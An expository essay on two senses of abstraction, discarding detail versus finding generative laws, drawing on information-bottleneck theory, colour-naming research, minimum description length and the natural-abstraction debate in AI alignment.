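# Two senses of abstraction: discarding detail and finding generative structure

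## What are the two senses of abstraction, and which claim runs them together?

Abstraction means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one. Physicists, philosophers and computer scientists all use the word, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it when they ask what concepts a machine forms as it learns from data. The word covers two quite different operations. A gas illustrates one and a planet the other.

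A litre of helium at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. A complete description would list three numbers for each atom's position and three more for its velocity. Temperature replaces that list with a single number, which measures the atoms' average energy of motion. If m is the mass of an atom, v its speed, k a fixed constant of physics and T the temperature, the average of ½mv² equals (3/2)kT. A vast number of different arrangements of atoms have the same average. For example, T doesn't change if every atom reverses direction or if any two atoms trade speeds. So no calculation can recover the atoms' positions and velocities from the temperature alone.

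Now suppose a planet orbits a star with nothing else nearby, and an astronomer records the planet's position once a day for a century. The record has 36,525 entries of three numbers each, or nearly 110,000 numbers. Newton's law of gravitation makes almost all of them redundant. Using the law, a short program can reconstruct the whole record from seven numbers, which give the star's mass and the planet's position and velocity on the first day.

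Physicists call the operation on the gas *coarse-graining*, which merges distinct cases into one by dropping the differences between them. The operation on the planet has no settled name, so we can call it *structural compression*. It replaces many descriptions with a short rule from which we can derive the cases again. Coarse-graining is a map f that sends many detailed cases x to the same label f(x). The learner then keeps the label and forgets x. Structural compression works in the opposite direction, using a rule g to produce x from a few inputs.

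Engineers draw a similar line between two ways of shrinking a computer file. They measure files in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Lossy compression, the kind behind most photographs on the web, throws away variations of colour that the eye would hardly notice. Lossless compression exploits regularities in the file and gives every bit back. The number of bits that it takes to write something down in a fixed code or language is its *description length*. At 32 bits a number, the astronomer's record has a description length of about 3.5 million bits, while the seven starting numbers take 224 and a program for the law perhaps a few thousand more. (Real planets also pull on one another, so this simple rule would miss slightly, and an exact recovery would need a list of the misses as well.)

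In practice the two operations often occur together. In a comment on *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, the essay's author imagines a general-purpose learner that receives an atom-by-atom description of the Solar System and has to predict roughly how the Earth will move over the next year. The learner could keep tracking atoms, or it could reduce each large body to a single point with a mass, discard everything else, and apply Cowell's method, which adds up the gravitational pulls on each body and moves it forward in small steps of time. The author thinks the second route is far more efficient and only marginally less accurate. Reducing the Earth to a point is coarse-graining, which permanently discards the detail about its atoms. The gravitational law inside Cowell's method is structural compression. The gain in efficiency depends on both.

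Using one word for both senses causes confusion. The same essay defines a natural abstraction as a summary that ignores low-level detail, then gives as a standard case of abstraction the step from 1 + 1 = 2 × 1 and 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 to n + n = 2n. That formula ignores nothing, since substituting 1 or 2 for n recovers the original equations, and the essay does admit to "abusing the terminology a bit". *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a later post on LessWrong, groups clusters, physical objects and arithmetic together under "compression". A few variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough to describe an apple, but they leave out most of its roughly 10²⁵ degrees of freedom. The fact that 3 + 2 = 5 replaces separate facts about sheep and coins without losing any of them, because each can be derived from it. Clustering can fit either sense. The post describes it as remembering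 a pointer to the cluster "and the differences", so a learner coarse-grains only if it discards those differences.

### What "more compute" can mean

Most of the argument about these operations concerns *neural networks*, programs that turn an input such as a picture or a sentence into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The *parameters* of a network are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large network has billions. During *training*, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the data and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

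A laboratory that trains a bigger network for longer usually increases several resources at once, and people then group them together as "more compute" or "more capacity". This question requires considering each resource separately.

| Resource | What it counts | What more of it could buy in the planet's case |
|---|---|---|
| Representation budget | Bits the learner can keep about each case | The planet's shape, spin and weather, besides its position |
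| Model budget | Bits the learner can spend on its general rule | A longer rule with corrections for other planets, or simply the whole table of positions |
| Compute for search | Steps available for finding a model (training) | More candidate laws to try against the record |
| Compute for use | Steps available each time the model runs | Smaller steps of time, or thousands of bodies in place of two |

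A shorter description can take more computation to use. Newton's law is shorter than a table of positions, but using it to follow an orbit step by step for a million years takes a great deal of arithmetic, while looking up an entry in the table is quick. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) separates length from computation in its definition. It first fixes the number of steps within which a model must run, then divides the information in the data into structure, which goes into the model, and what remains unpredictable to an observer with that many steps.

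### Where the claim comes from

The idea that more compute means finer concepts is part of a debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Some in that field hope that machines will arrive at roughly the same concepts as people. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gave an influential argument for this, using trees as an example.

Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. In neural networks trained only to predict, by contrast, researchers can find a single unit, or a direction in the activity of a few units, that responds to trees. He explains this by arguing that "tree" summarises the information that is relevant far away. Noise in everything between the tree and the observer wipes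 out the effects of details such as the exact positions of the molecules and the pattern of the bark, so a system can use the summary to predict distant things without tracking all the detail. A low-level physics model needs no such summaries, he writes, because there "we do pass around massive amounts of information all the time". Real systems will have nothing like that capacity soon, so he expects good predictors to use natural abstractions for the foreseeable future.

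The resource in this passage is mainly the representation budget, the amount of information the system carries about each thing. "Abstraction" here can only mean coarse-graining, because the molecular simulator that supposedly needs no abstractions still runs on the laws of physics. Those laws are among the best examples of structural compression, and without them the simulator could not compute the next moment.

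Later writers moved the argument from information to computation, often without saying so. A reviewer commenting on Wentworth's post describes a natural abstraction as something any model must contain unless the model needs too much computation. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, rejects most of Wentworth's hypothesis but agrees that a system able to model every detail of the world perfectly could do without abstractions. To show what might push a system to abstract, he describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor, can flip the colour of the square beneath it, and scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. One program that plays perfectly is a lookup table with two instructions for every square, 72 in all. Harwood suggests that if training penalised long programs, it might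 instead produce a program with four instructions, which refer only to "top half" and "bottom half".

This is a thought experiment, and Harwood trained nothing. The short program has merged 18 squares into a category and dropped their coordinates, as coarse-graining does. Yet both programs observe the full grid, so the limited resource is the model budget. The four instructions, with a definition of the two halves, are also enough to reconstruct all 72, as an orbital law reconstructs a table of positions. The pressure towards short programs has therefore produced both a merged category and a compact rule. In the later discussion, a defender of the hypothesis replied that a system could avoid natural abstractions only with enormous resources, such as exponentially large amounts of compute for a quantum-level simulation. Harwood accepted this and repeated that a system has less need of abstractions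 if its compute is unconstrained, or if nothing selects for "short/quick programs". That phrase combines two different resources, program length and running time, and the lookup table is quick but long.

In a comment on *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, a reader who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that AI systems far beyond human ability might become inscrutable again, because they would use lower-level representations that people cannot access. Tiny gains in detail might compound into large gains in prediction when a model combines a great many of them, and the commenter asks whether anyone could prove that the compute required will always be out of reach. The author replies that the hypothesis does depend on something like this. The author thinks an AI may well discover new low-level concepts, but would use them alongside the high-level ones, which are already as efficient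 as they can be for their tasks. Modelling individual atoms would take far more compute and improve the predictions little, if at all. The author compares this to people still using Newton's laws even though they have, in principle, enough compute to model things at a lower level.

The reply is sensible about compute, but its analogy changes the subject. The commenter asked whether a machine would stop merging atoms into people and trees. Newton's laws are a short rule, not a merged category of that sort. Whether a learner with more compute would abandon a short rule, keep it or find a better one is a separate question from whether it would start to track atoms.

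A related worry is about how alien an AI's concepts are, not how detailed they are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's (2024) best guess is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, expects AI systems' concepts to grow more alien as the systems grow more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI, and that he expects larger mismatches in concepts that concern action or the AI's own internals. People also have the concept of an electron, which is about as low-level as concepts go, so a more detailed concept need not be more alien. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, predicts instead that AI systems will become easier to interpret as they grow more powerful.

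### The argument in steps

All of this is argument from examples; none of these writers measured a network's concepts before and after an increase in compute. Nor does any of them defend "more compute means finer concepts" as a thesis in so many words. It is what remains of the exchange when the resources and the operations lose their separate names. With the names restored, there are three statements to test:

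1. A larger representation budget weakens the pressure to merge cases.
2. More compute for search may uncover shorter rules, or rules that cover more cases.
3. "Finer concepts" describes only the effect in statement 1.

Wentworth's own account of why summaries work gives a reason to doubt Statement 1. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he points out that across the sciences a few numbers are enough for broad classes of predictions about distant things, such as the speed of a sled. If only the speed matters, storing the grain of the wood doesn't help, so a learner with more memory may keep the same categories. Comparing small and large networks trained on the same data would test this. If the small network's categories also appear intact in the large one, limited memory does not explain them.

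Statement 2 is only that search *may* succeed, and search cannot find a short rule for some data, such as a sequence of fair coin tosses. Where a short rule does exist, a learner would count against the statement if its predictions kept improving with training but it acquired only more special cases. One test would be to train a network on the orbits of planets around some stars, then check whether its predictions hold for a star of very different mass, as they should if the network has found the law.

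Facts could overturn Statement 3, even though it looks like a point about words. If coarse-graining and structural compression turned out to be two settings of a single trade-off, one scale of fineness might measure both. The two might also be distinct but still occur together, with finer distinctions usually leading to deeper laws. For example, Johannes Kepler gave up a promising model of the orbit of Mars because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. With coarser records, he would have had no reason to continue the search that led him to the ellipse.

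## What does extra capacity do to concepts made by discarding detail?

For concepts made by discarding detail, the most important resource is the representation budget, the number of bits a learner can use for its representation. Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of Claude Shannon's work, relates this number (the "rate") to the error the learner has to accept (the "distortion"). We can use it to work out exactly when a larger budget leads to finer categories.

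### The fewest bits for a tolerated error

A rate-distortion problem starts with a source, which produces cases x with known probabilities. A coding scheme gives each case a label t, and a distortion measure d(x,t) measures the error of replacing x with t. *Mutual information*, written I(X;T), is the average reduction, in bits, in our uncertainty about the case once we know its label. With eight equally likely cases, a label that identifies the case carries three bits of information about it, while a label that only narrows the possibilities to four cases carries one bit.

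The rate-distortion function is then:

R(D) = the smallest I(X;T) among all schemes whose average distortion is at most D

For example, suppose the source produces a number anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A learner sorts the numbers into k equal bins and reports the midpoint of the bin. Each bin has width 1/k, so the error is equally likely to be anything from −1/(2k) to 1/(2k), and the average of its square is 1/(12k²). With a single bin the learner stores nothing, always answers ½, and has a mean squared error of 1/12. Four bins take two bits and bring the error down to 1/192. Eight bins take three bits and bring it down to 1/768. Each extra bit halves the width of the bins and so divides the error by four. (Codes that handle long runs of numbers together do slightly better than this, but they save at most about a quarter of a bit per number.)

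In this example, more capacity means finer concepts. Finitely many bits can't specify an arbitrary number exactly, so a larger budget always reduces the error, and the learner uses it to make narrower bins. The gains shrink quickly, since the first bit takes 1/16 off the error and the third only 1/256.

But this conclusion depends on measuring error by squared distance. If all that matters is whether the number is above ½, two bins remove the error completely and further bits are useless. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argue that the main problem with rate-distortion theory is that someone has to specify the distortion measure in advance, and that choice already determines which features of the source count. In their example of speech, a transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words, but nobody can write down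 the "correct" distortion measure for sound waves.

### Letting the task define the error

Their solution is to name a second variable, Y, that the learner wants to know about. For a speech recording X, Y could be the words spoken or it could be the identity of the speaker, and the two choices lead to different categories of sound. The learner then picks the labelling that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

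The first term is the number of bits the label keeps about the case, and the second contains the number of bits it gives about Y. The constant β sets how many bits the learner will store to gain one bit about Y. Tishby and colleagues called the scheme the *information bottleneck* because the information X carries about Y must pass through a limited label.

A label can't give more bits about Y than it holds about X. So if β is below 1, the weighted gain in bits about Y never outweighs the bits stored about X, and the best solution puts everything in one category. As β grows without limit, it favours ever more detail. In between, the learner keeps storing bits until the next one would add less than 1/β bits about Y.

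The minimisation also determines which cases go together. In the optimal scheme, the probability of giving case x the label t is proportional to

p(t) × exp(−β × D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

where p(t) is how often the label occurs overall. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the predictions made from t match those made from x. Nobody put this measure in by hand; it comes out of the minimisation. Two cases that predict the same things about Y get the same label probabilities, however different they are in other respects. (Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connect this to "causal states", which group histories by what they predict.)

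β is a price and the representation budget is a limit, so the two are not the same thing. In most problems, though, a learner with a larger budget can reach solutions that belong to a higher β, so we can see what a growing budget does by raising β slowly and watching the categories.

### How one category becomes two

The clearest account of what happens comes from a method for sorting data points into clusters. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) explains the method by analogy with the slow cooling of a material. Each cluster has a centre, and each point belongs to every cluster with some probability. The method minimises the average squared distance from points to centres minus a "temperature" τ times the randomness of the memberships. High τ corresponds to low β.

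At a very high temperature every point belongs about equally to every cluster, so all the centres end up at the average of the data. There may be thousands of centres available, but in effect there is one cluster. Rose showed that as the temperature τ falls, a cluster splits along the direction in which its points are most spread out, when τ reaches twice their variance in that direction.

We can follow a split by hand in a simplified version of an example from *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026), which uses two groups of points around −2 and 2. Put half the points at exactly −2 and half at exactly 2, and place two centres at −a and a. A point at 2 then belongs to the nearer centre with probability 1/(1 + e^(−8a/τ)). Each centre moves to the weighted average of its points, and it stops moving when

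a = 2 tanh(4a/τ)

One solution is always a = 0, with both centres in the middle, and it is the only one if τ is 8 or more. Below 8, a second solution appears and the centres move apart, to about ±1.2 when τ is 7 and about ±1.9 when τ is 4. The variance of these points is 4, so Rose's rule predicts a split at exactly 8.

Tishby and colleagues report the same behaviour in the information bottleneck, where categories split at critical values of β and form a hierarchy. So even where a larger budget produces finer categories, it does so in steps. Between splits, the existing categories move and their boundaries sharpen.

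A category can also split if the data spread out, even when the temperature stays the same. *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) uses Rose's threshold to calculate how far a population can change before an existing clustering stops being stable. A learner that meets more varied cases may therefore form finer categories without gaining any capacity.

Rose also ran the method on points drawn from six round clouds of equal width. As the temperature fell, the number of clusters rose from one to six, one at a time. When the temperature reached the critical value for the clouds themselves, the clusters multiplied suddenly, and one of his plots shows 19. A round cloud has no longest direction, so it has no natural line to split along. The first six clusters correspond to something in the data. The later ones only cut featureless clouds into pieces, because any reduction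 in spread still counts as an improvement under squared distance.

Another of Rose's experiments bears on compute for search. He ran a standard clustering algorithm from 25 random starting points on a harder mixture of six clouds. Only one run reached the algorithm's lowest mean squared error, 6.4, and 80% got stuck at 12.5. Slow cooling reached 5.7 by putting the clusters in better places, without dividing the data more finely. Here better search produced better concepts at the same level of detail.

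### Where splitting stops

Suppose eight equally likely items fall into two groups of four, and only an item's group matters. Naming the item takes three bits and naming the group takes one, but either label gives the one bit relevant to the task. In the information bottleneck, a single category scores 0, the two groups score 1 − β, and eight separate items score 3 − β. The lowest score is best, so the learner should use one category when β is below 1 and two when it is above. Eight categories are never best at any finite β, and a learner with a three-bit budget does no better than a learner with one bit.

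Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove this for every problem in which the case fully determines the answer. As the budget grows, the information about Y rises bit for bit until it covers the whole answer, then stays flat. The result also implies that, with a budget of half a bit for the eight items, one optimal scheme is to name the group half the time, at random, and otherwise say nothing. An optimal use of a limited budget is therefore not always a sensible coarse concept.

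Most tasks are less tidy. Suppose the items only change the chance of some event. In one group, two items give it a 90% chance and two give it 80%, while in the other, two give it 20% and two give it 10%. Naming the group yields 0.390 bits about the event. A second bit can separate the 90% items from the 80% items and the 20% items from the 10% items, but this adds only about a seventieth of a bit. A learner choosing between these two labellings should use the second bit only if β is above about 70. A third bit would separate items that give the event the same chance, so it adds no information about the event.

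| Bits kept about each case | Mean squared error for a number between 0 and 1 | Bits gained about the group | Bits gained about the uncertain event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/48 | 1 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 1/192 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 1/768 | 1 | 0.405 |

Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* for a question if it keeps everything in the data that bears on that question. The group's name is sufficient when only the group matters. For the uncertain event, the learner needs to keep the item's percentage. Once a learner has the smallest sufficient summary, finer categories can't help with that question. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, most probability distributions have no exactly sufficient summary smaller than the data, which is why Tishby and colleagues settled for a trade-off between the summary's size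 and how much relevant information it keeps. We should therefore expect the value of extra distinctions in real tasks to fall off gradually more often than abruptly.

So more capacity produces finer concepts only while the task rewards the extra distinctions. This supports the doubt in the previous section about a learner that stores the grain of the wood when it only needs the speed of the sled. But it doesn't show that a learner with a large capacity will keep coarse categories. If storage isn't penalized, keeping all eight items apart scores the same as keeping two groups. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that ordinary training of a neural network to classify things doesn't explicitly penalize storage. The theory therefore allows such a network either to keep useless detail or to drop it. Which of these happens depends on the details of training, and only experiments can settle it.

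A tie of this kind also breaks if the task changes and the learner has to tell apart the items within a group, because only the eight-way labelling is enough for that. A learner that expects many different tasks has a reason to keep distinctions that no single task would justify.

Discarding detail can save computation and measurement as well as storage. In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015) ask how a scientist should choose a coarse description of something that changes over time, such as a flock of birds. The full state gives the position and velocity of every bird, but the scientist may only want to predict where the centre of the flock will be. A coarse description needs a map from full states to coarse ones, a rule that moves the coarse state forward in time, and a way to calculate the centre from the coarse state. Wolpert and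 colleagues propose choosing all three together to balance prediction error against the computation and initial measurements required.

The best argument for the popular claim, read as a claim about compute, is that a more detailed description that was once impractical can become the best one when each step of computation takes fewer resources. But the added detail has to improve the prediction the scientist cares about. If following each wing beat doesn't help us predict the path of the flock's centre, more efficient computation gives us no reason to follow wing beats.

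### Colour words as a test

Colour is a good place to look for this trade-off in human concepts, because people can see far more shades than any language has common words for, and languages vary widely in how many words they use. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues tested whether colour vocabularies come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

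They used the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and added similar data for English. For each language they calculated how often speakers used each word for each chip. They excluded 15 of the survey's languages from the scoring because there were too few answers per chip.

In their model, a speaker sees a chip and names its colour, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly imprecise, so the model represents it as a distribution over nearby shades in a space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look. A vocabulary's complexity is the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's idea. Its accuracy is the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. For each language, the researchers found the value of β at which the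 vocabulary came closest to the theoretical optimum, then measured the remaining gap.

The gap averaged 0.18 bits, against 0.70 for an adapted version of an earlier model of efficient naming. To check that the test wasn't too easy, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its colour categories together around the colour wheel. This kept the number and arrangement of the categories but moved them to different hues. In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary scored better than all of its variants, and in the rest it scored better than most of them.

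The model requires an estimate of how often people talk about each colour, and the researchers derived it from the naming data themselves, which risks circularity. To guard against this, they scored languages that they had left out of the estimate. When they instead assumed that people mention all colours equally often, the average gap rose only to 0.24. But the predicted categories then looked much less like the real ones, with the difference between real and predicted naming rising from 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 means identical. The evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model predicts the exact shapes of their categories.

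As β rises, the model's colour categories split much as Rose's clusters do. A green category appears, then a blue one, each weak at first and then stronger. This roughly follows the order that the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for how languages acquire colour words: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The model's main failure is predicting that yellow should emerge first. The simplest vocabularies in the survey have words for black, white and red but no dominant word for yellow.

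The best-fitting β averaged about 1.03, just above the point at which any distinction is worth making, and small differences in β account for much of the variety among the languages. This is good evidence that vocabularies follow the trade-off, but not that capacity moves a language along it. The researchers fitted β to the words and didn't measure anyone's memory separately. They also assumed the same needs for every culture, but a language could have few colour words because its speakers have little use for more. A short list of colour words therefore doesn't show that the people who use it can remember fewer colours.

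Later work has mostly asked where the efficiency comes from. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks invented vocabularies about as efficient and as simple as human ones, but this depended on having to communicate in discrete symbols. The constraint came from the channel between the networks, so human biology may not be needed to explain the result. It also suggests that a speaker with a great deal of memory could still end up with coarse words if the channel is narrow.

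Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, modelled neural networks that learn a vocabulary from earlier networks and also use it to communicate. Learning and communication together produced efficient vocabularies that resembled human ones, while either alone did so less clearly. The researchers also tested a rival explanation based on convexity. A category is convex if it includes everything between any two of its members, and such categories may be easier to learn. This explanation also fitted less clearly. It has not been ruled out, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, treat ease of learning and efficient communication as two leading explanations of what word meanings have in common across languages.

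*Why do objects have many names?* (2024) adds that the right level of detail changes from one moment to the next. If a scene contains several kinds of flower, "flowers" won't pick out the kind you mean, but "daisies" will. In its analysis of English and Mandarin colour names, vocabularies with overlapping words did better than those with one fixed word per colour. So people keep both fine and coarse concepts and choose between them according to the task.

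*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that AI systems that handle both images and text settle on 21 common colour terms, compared with 11 basic ones in studies of people. We can't tell from this whether a larger representation budget contributed to the finer distinctions. Some of the models kept to the core terms while others added words for light and dark shades, and the choice of language model affected the naming independently of how the system processed images.

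### Does losing detail make a learner abstract?

So far the learner has formed categories because it could not keep everything. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a post on Princeton's AI blog, Conklin extends this idea to learning in general. He writes that "a lossless format memorizes", whereas "a lossy format is forced to abstract". A lossless copy keeps every detail of a recording, so two slightly different recordings of the same song may have almost no bits in common. A lossy format drops what doesn't matter for its purpose, which brings similar things closer together. Conklin thinks this is why large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can answer questions they have never seen.

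He is right that these models lose information. He puts the training text at tens of terabytes and the finished model at gigabytes, a reduction of a thousandfold or more. Good lossless compressors shrink English text by about a factor of ten, so a model of that size can't contain all of the training text.

This doesn't show that losing detail produces the abstraction. A program that deletes the second half of every recording loses detail but learns nothing about music. Even a theoretically optimal scheme may not give a useful concept, as with the one that names the group half the time and otherwise stays silent. Loss forces a learner to merge cases, but whether it merges the right ones depends on the task and on how well the learner has searched. Conklin partly allows for this by saying that a good format keeps the information needed for a goal.

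The other half of his contrast is weaker. Conklin defines lossless compression as finding redundancy in data and encoding it more efficiently. A lookup table is lossless and only memorises, but it finds no redundancy. His contrast leaves out the lossless codes that save space by finding a rule. One example is the program that rebuilds a century of planetary positions from Newton's law and seven numbers. It keeps every day distinct, and it can predict the day after the record ends. It also has the property that Conklin credits to lossy formats, because two planets on slightly different orbits around the same star have nearly the same seven numbers.

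## How can a short law describe the data without discarding any of it?

If a law's predictions are slightly off, the law and a list of its errors together still reproduce the data exactly. When the errors are small, the law and the list take up far less space than the original record. The theory behind this kind of encoding dates from the 1960s, when three mathematicians asked how short the description of a single string of digits can be.

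### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea now called *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. The program must print x exactly, so K(x) measures lossless compression. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrast it with Shannon's theory, which requires the probability of each message. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string, whatever produced it.

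In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

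The remaining string has four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. We can describe it by giving the number of 1s, which takes about 14 bits, and then the string's position in a numbered list of all the 10,000-bit strings with that many 1s. The position takes about 7,200 bits because the list is so long, but the whole description is still more than a quarter shorter than the string. The number of 1s is the string's structure, and the position is noise in the sense that we can only look it up.

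### The two-part code

A *two-part code* makes the same division for any data. If H is a hypothesis about the data x, the length of the code is

L(H) − log₂ P(x|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, including any numbers in it. P(x|H) is the probability of the observed data under the hypothesis, and −log₂ converts it to bits. An observation with a probability of ½ takes one bit, one with a probability of 1/32 takes five, and one that is certain under the hypothesis takes none. The second term is therefore the length of the residual, the part of the data that we have to list separately. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the hypothesis with the smallest total, a rule now known as the minimum description length principle.

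In an example with invented numbers, an observer records 1,000 sightings of a planet, each with two coordinates for the planet's place in the sky. At 20 bits per coordinate, the table is 40,000 bits long. We assume everyone knows the dates and the observer's position.

The hypothesis consists of a 300-bit rule for calculating elliptical orbits and seven 30-bit numbers, which take 210 bits in total. The numbers give the ellipse's size and shape, three angles for its orientation, a date when the planet is closest to its star, and the time one orbit takes. They carry the same information as the star's mass and the planet's starting position and velocity.

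The predictions miss slightly because the observer's instrument isn't perfect. Suppose each miss is one of 32 equally likely values, measured in units of the last recorded digit. Each recorded coordinate then has probability 1/32 under the hypothesis and takes five bits to encode. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply and the bits add, so 2,000 coordinates take 10,000 bits. The whole code takes 300 + 210 + 10,000 = 10,510 bits, about a quarter of the size of the original table.

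A reader can restore the table by calculating each predicted coordinate and adding the listed residual, which gives the recorded value to the last digit. The rule narrows each coordinate from about a million possible values to 32, and the residual identifies the right one. Without the residuals, the remaining 510 bits would describe a smooth orbit, but nobody could recover the sightings from it.

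Under the formula, adding detail to the hypothesis is worthwhile only if it shortens the residual by more bits than it adds. Suppose a correction for the pull of a second planet takes 60 bits to describe and shortens the residual by a tenth of a bit per coordinate. Over 2,000 coordinates it saves 200 bits, so the observer should include it. Over 200 coordinates it would save only 20, so the observer should leave it out. The best hypothesis can therefore become more detailed as the record grows, even if the planet and the observer's computer stay the same.

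The same reasoning applies to how precisely we state the seven numbers. Cutting them to 20 bits each would save 70 bits, but if the less accurate orbit added a single bit to each miss, the residual would grow by 2,000 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) notes that choosing the precision of the parameters is difficult for a large neural network, and that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available. Other codes avoid writing out the parameters, for example by predicting each observation from the earlier ones and storing only the misses. We'll keep using the two-part code because it separates the law from the residual.

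An observer could move all the misses from the residual into the law without changing the total much, so the total alone doesn't determine where the law ends and the residual begins. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore choose the shortest model among those that achieve the smallest total. This model, which they call the *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic*, contains all the structure in the data and none of the noise.

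### One rule for six planets

Now suppose the observer has 1,000 sightings of each of six planets around the same star. With a separate rule for every planet, the code takes 6 × 10,510 = 63,060 bits. But the rule for calculating an ellipse is the same for all six, so the observer can state it once and save 1,500 bits.

Kepler's third law shortens the description further. If T is the time a planet takes to go round and a is half the length of its ellipse, then T² = Ca³, where C is the same for all six planets. The observer can therefore store one value of C, which takes 30 bits, instead of six values of T, which take 180.

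| Description of the six tables (invented numbers) | Rules | Orbital numbers | Residual | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | – | – | – | 240,000 |
| A separate rule for each planet | 1,800 | 1,260 | 60,000 | 63,060 |
| One shared rule | 300 | 1,260 | 60,000 | 61,560 |
| Shared rule plus Kepler's third law | 300, plus the cost of stating the law | 1,110 | 60,000 | 61,410, plus the cost of stating the law |

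The third law is one of the great discoveries in the history of astronomy, but it saves only 150 bits, about a quarter of one per cent, before counting the bits needed to state it. The saving in file size alone would hardly justify including it.

The saving looks small partly because most of the total is noise. Of the 61,410 bits, 60,000 record the instrument's errors, and no law about planets can reduce that number. The saving of 150 bits is nearly a tenth of the 1,560 bits that describe the planets themselves.

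More importantly, the law also applies to planets that aren't in the table. An observer who knows the size of a seventh planet's orbit can use Kepler's law to predict how long the planet will take to go round. The six separate values of T wouldn't be enough for this prediction. Each extra body also saves another 30 bits, while the number of bits needed to state the law stays the same. If stating the law took 300 bits, using it would take more bits than listing every period for six planets, the same number for eleven, and about 29,700 fewer for a thousand asteroids.

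Jupiter's moons also obey T² = Ca³, but with a different C, and Newton's theory of gravitation gives C in terms of the mass of the central body. So a law that saves only a few bits in one table may also connect that table to many others.

A law can save many bits without being deep. Suppose the observer discovers that the telescope leans slightly, and correcting for this takes one bit off every miss. The correction would save 12,000 bits across the six tables, eighty times as much as Kepler's third law, but we would learn nothing about planets from it. To judge how deep a law is, we need to consider both how much it shortens the description of the data we have and what else it applies to.

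### Unification as explanation

Philosophers of science reached a similar idea by asking what makes an explanation good. Michael Friedman (1974) proposed that science explains by unifying, which leaves us fewer independent facts to accept. Newton's laws explain falling apples, the tides and the orbits of planets, so we no longer have to accept each as a separate, unexplained fact.

Counting facts is difficult because anyone can join two unrelated laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman tried to prevent this by counting only laws that we could have grounds for accepting independently of one another. In 1976 Philip Kitcher showed that this definition had serious technical problems, especially with explanations that draw on several independent laws at once. Some later philosophers think a modified version escapes his objection. Measuring description length avoids the original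 counting problem, because joining two laws with "and" saves no bits.

Kitcher's own account (1989) counts patterns of argument rather than facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a pattern is an argument with blanks in it, along with instructions for filling them in. A pattern is more *stringent* the more its instructions restrict which arguments fit it. Stringency matters because a pattern that fit any argument would unify everything without explaining it. For Kitcher, science explains by deriving as many conclusions as possible from a few stringent patterns, which leaves fewer kinds of fact that we simply have to take as given.

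Kitcher used this to solve an old puzzle about a flagpole. We can calculate the length of its shadow from its height, or its height from its shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. He pointed out that we already derive the dimensions of poles, mountains and stars from how they formed and what has happened to them since. Adding a pattern that derives heights from shadows would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions. Replacing the old pattern with it would lose conclusions, since many objects have no suitable shadow. The shadow pattern therefore does not belong in the best set.

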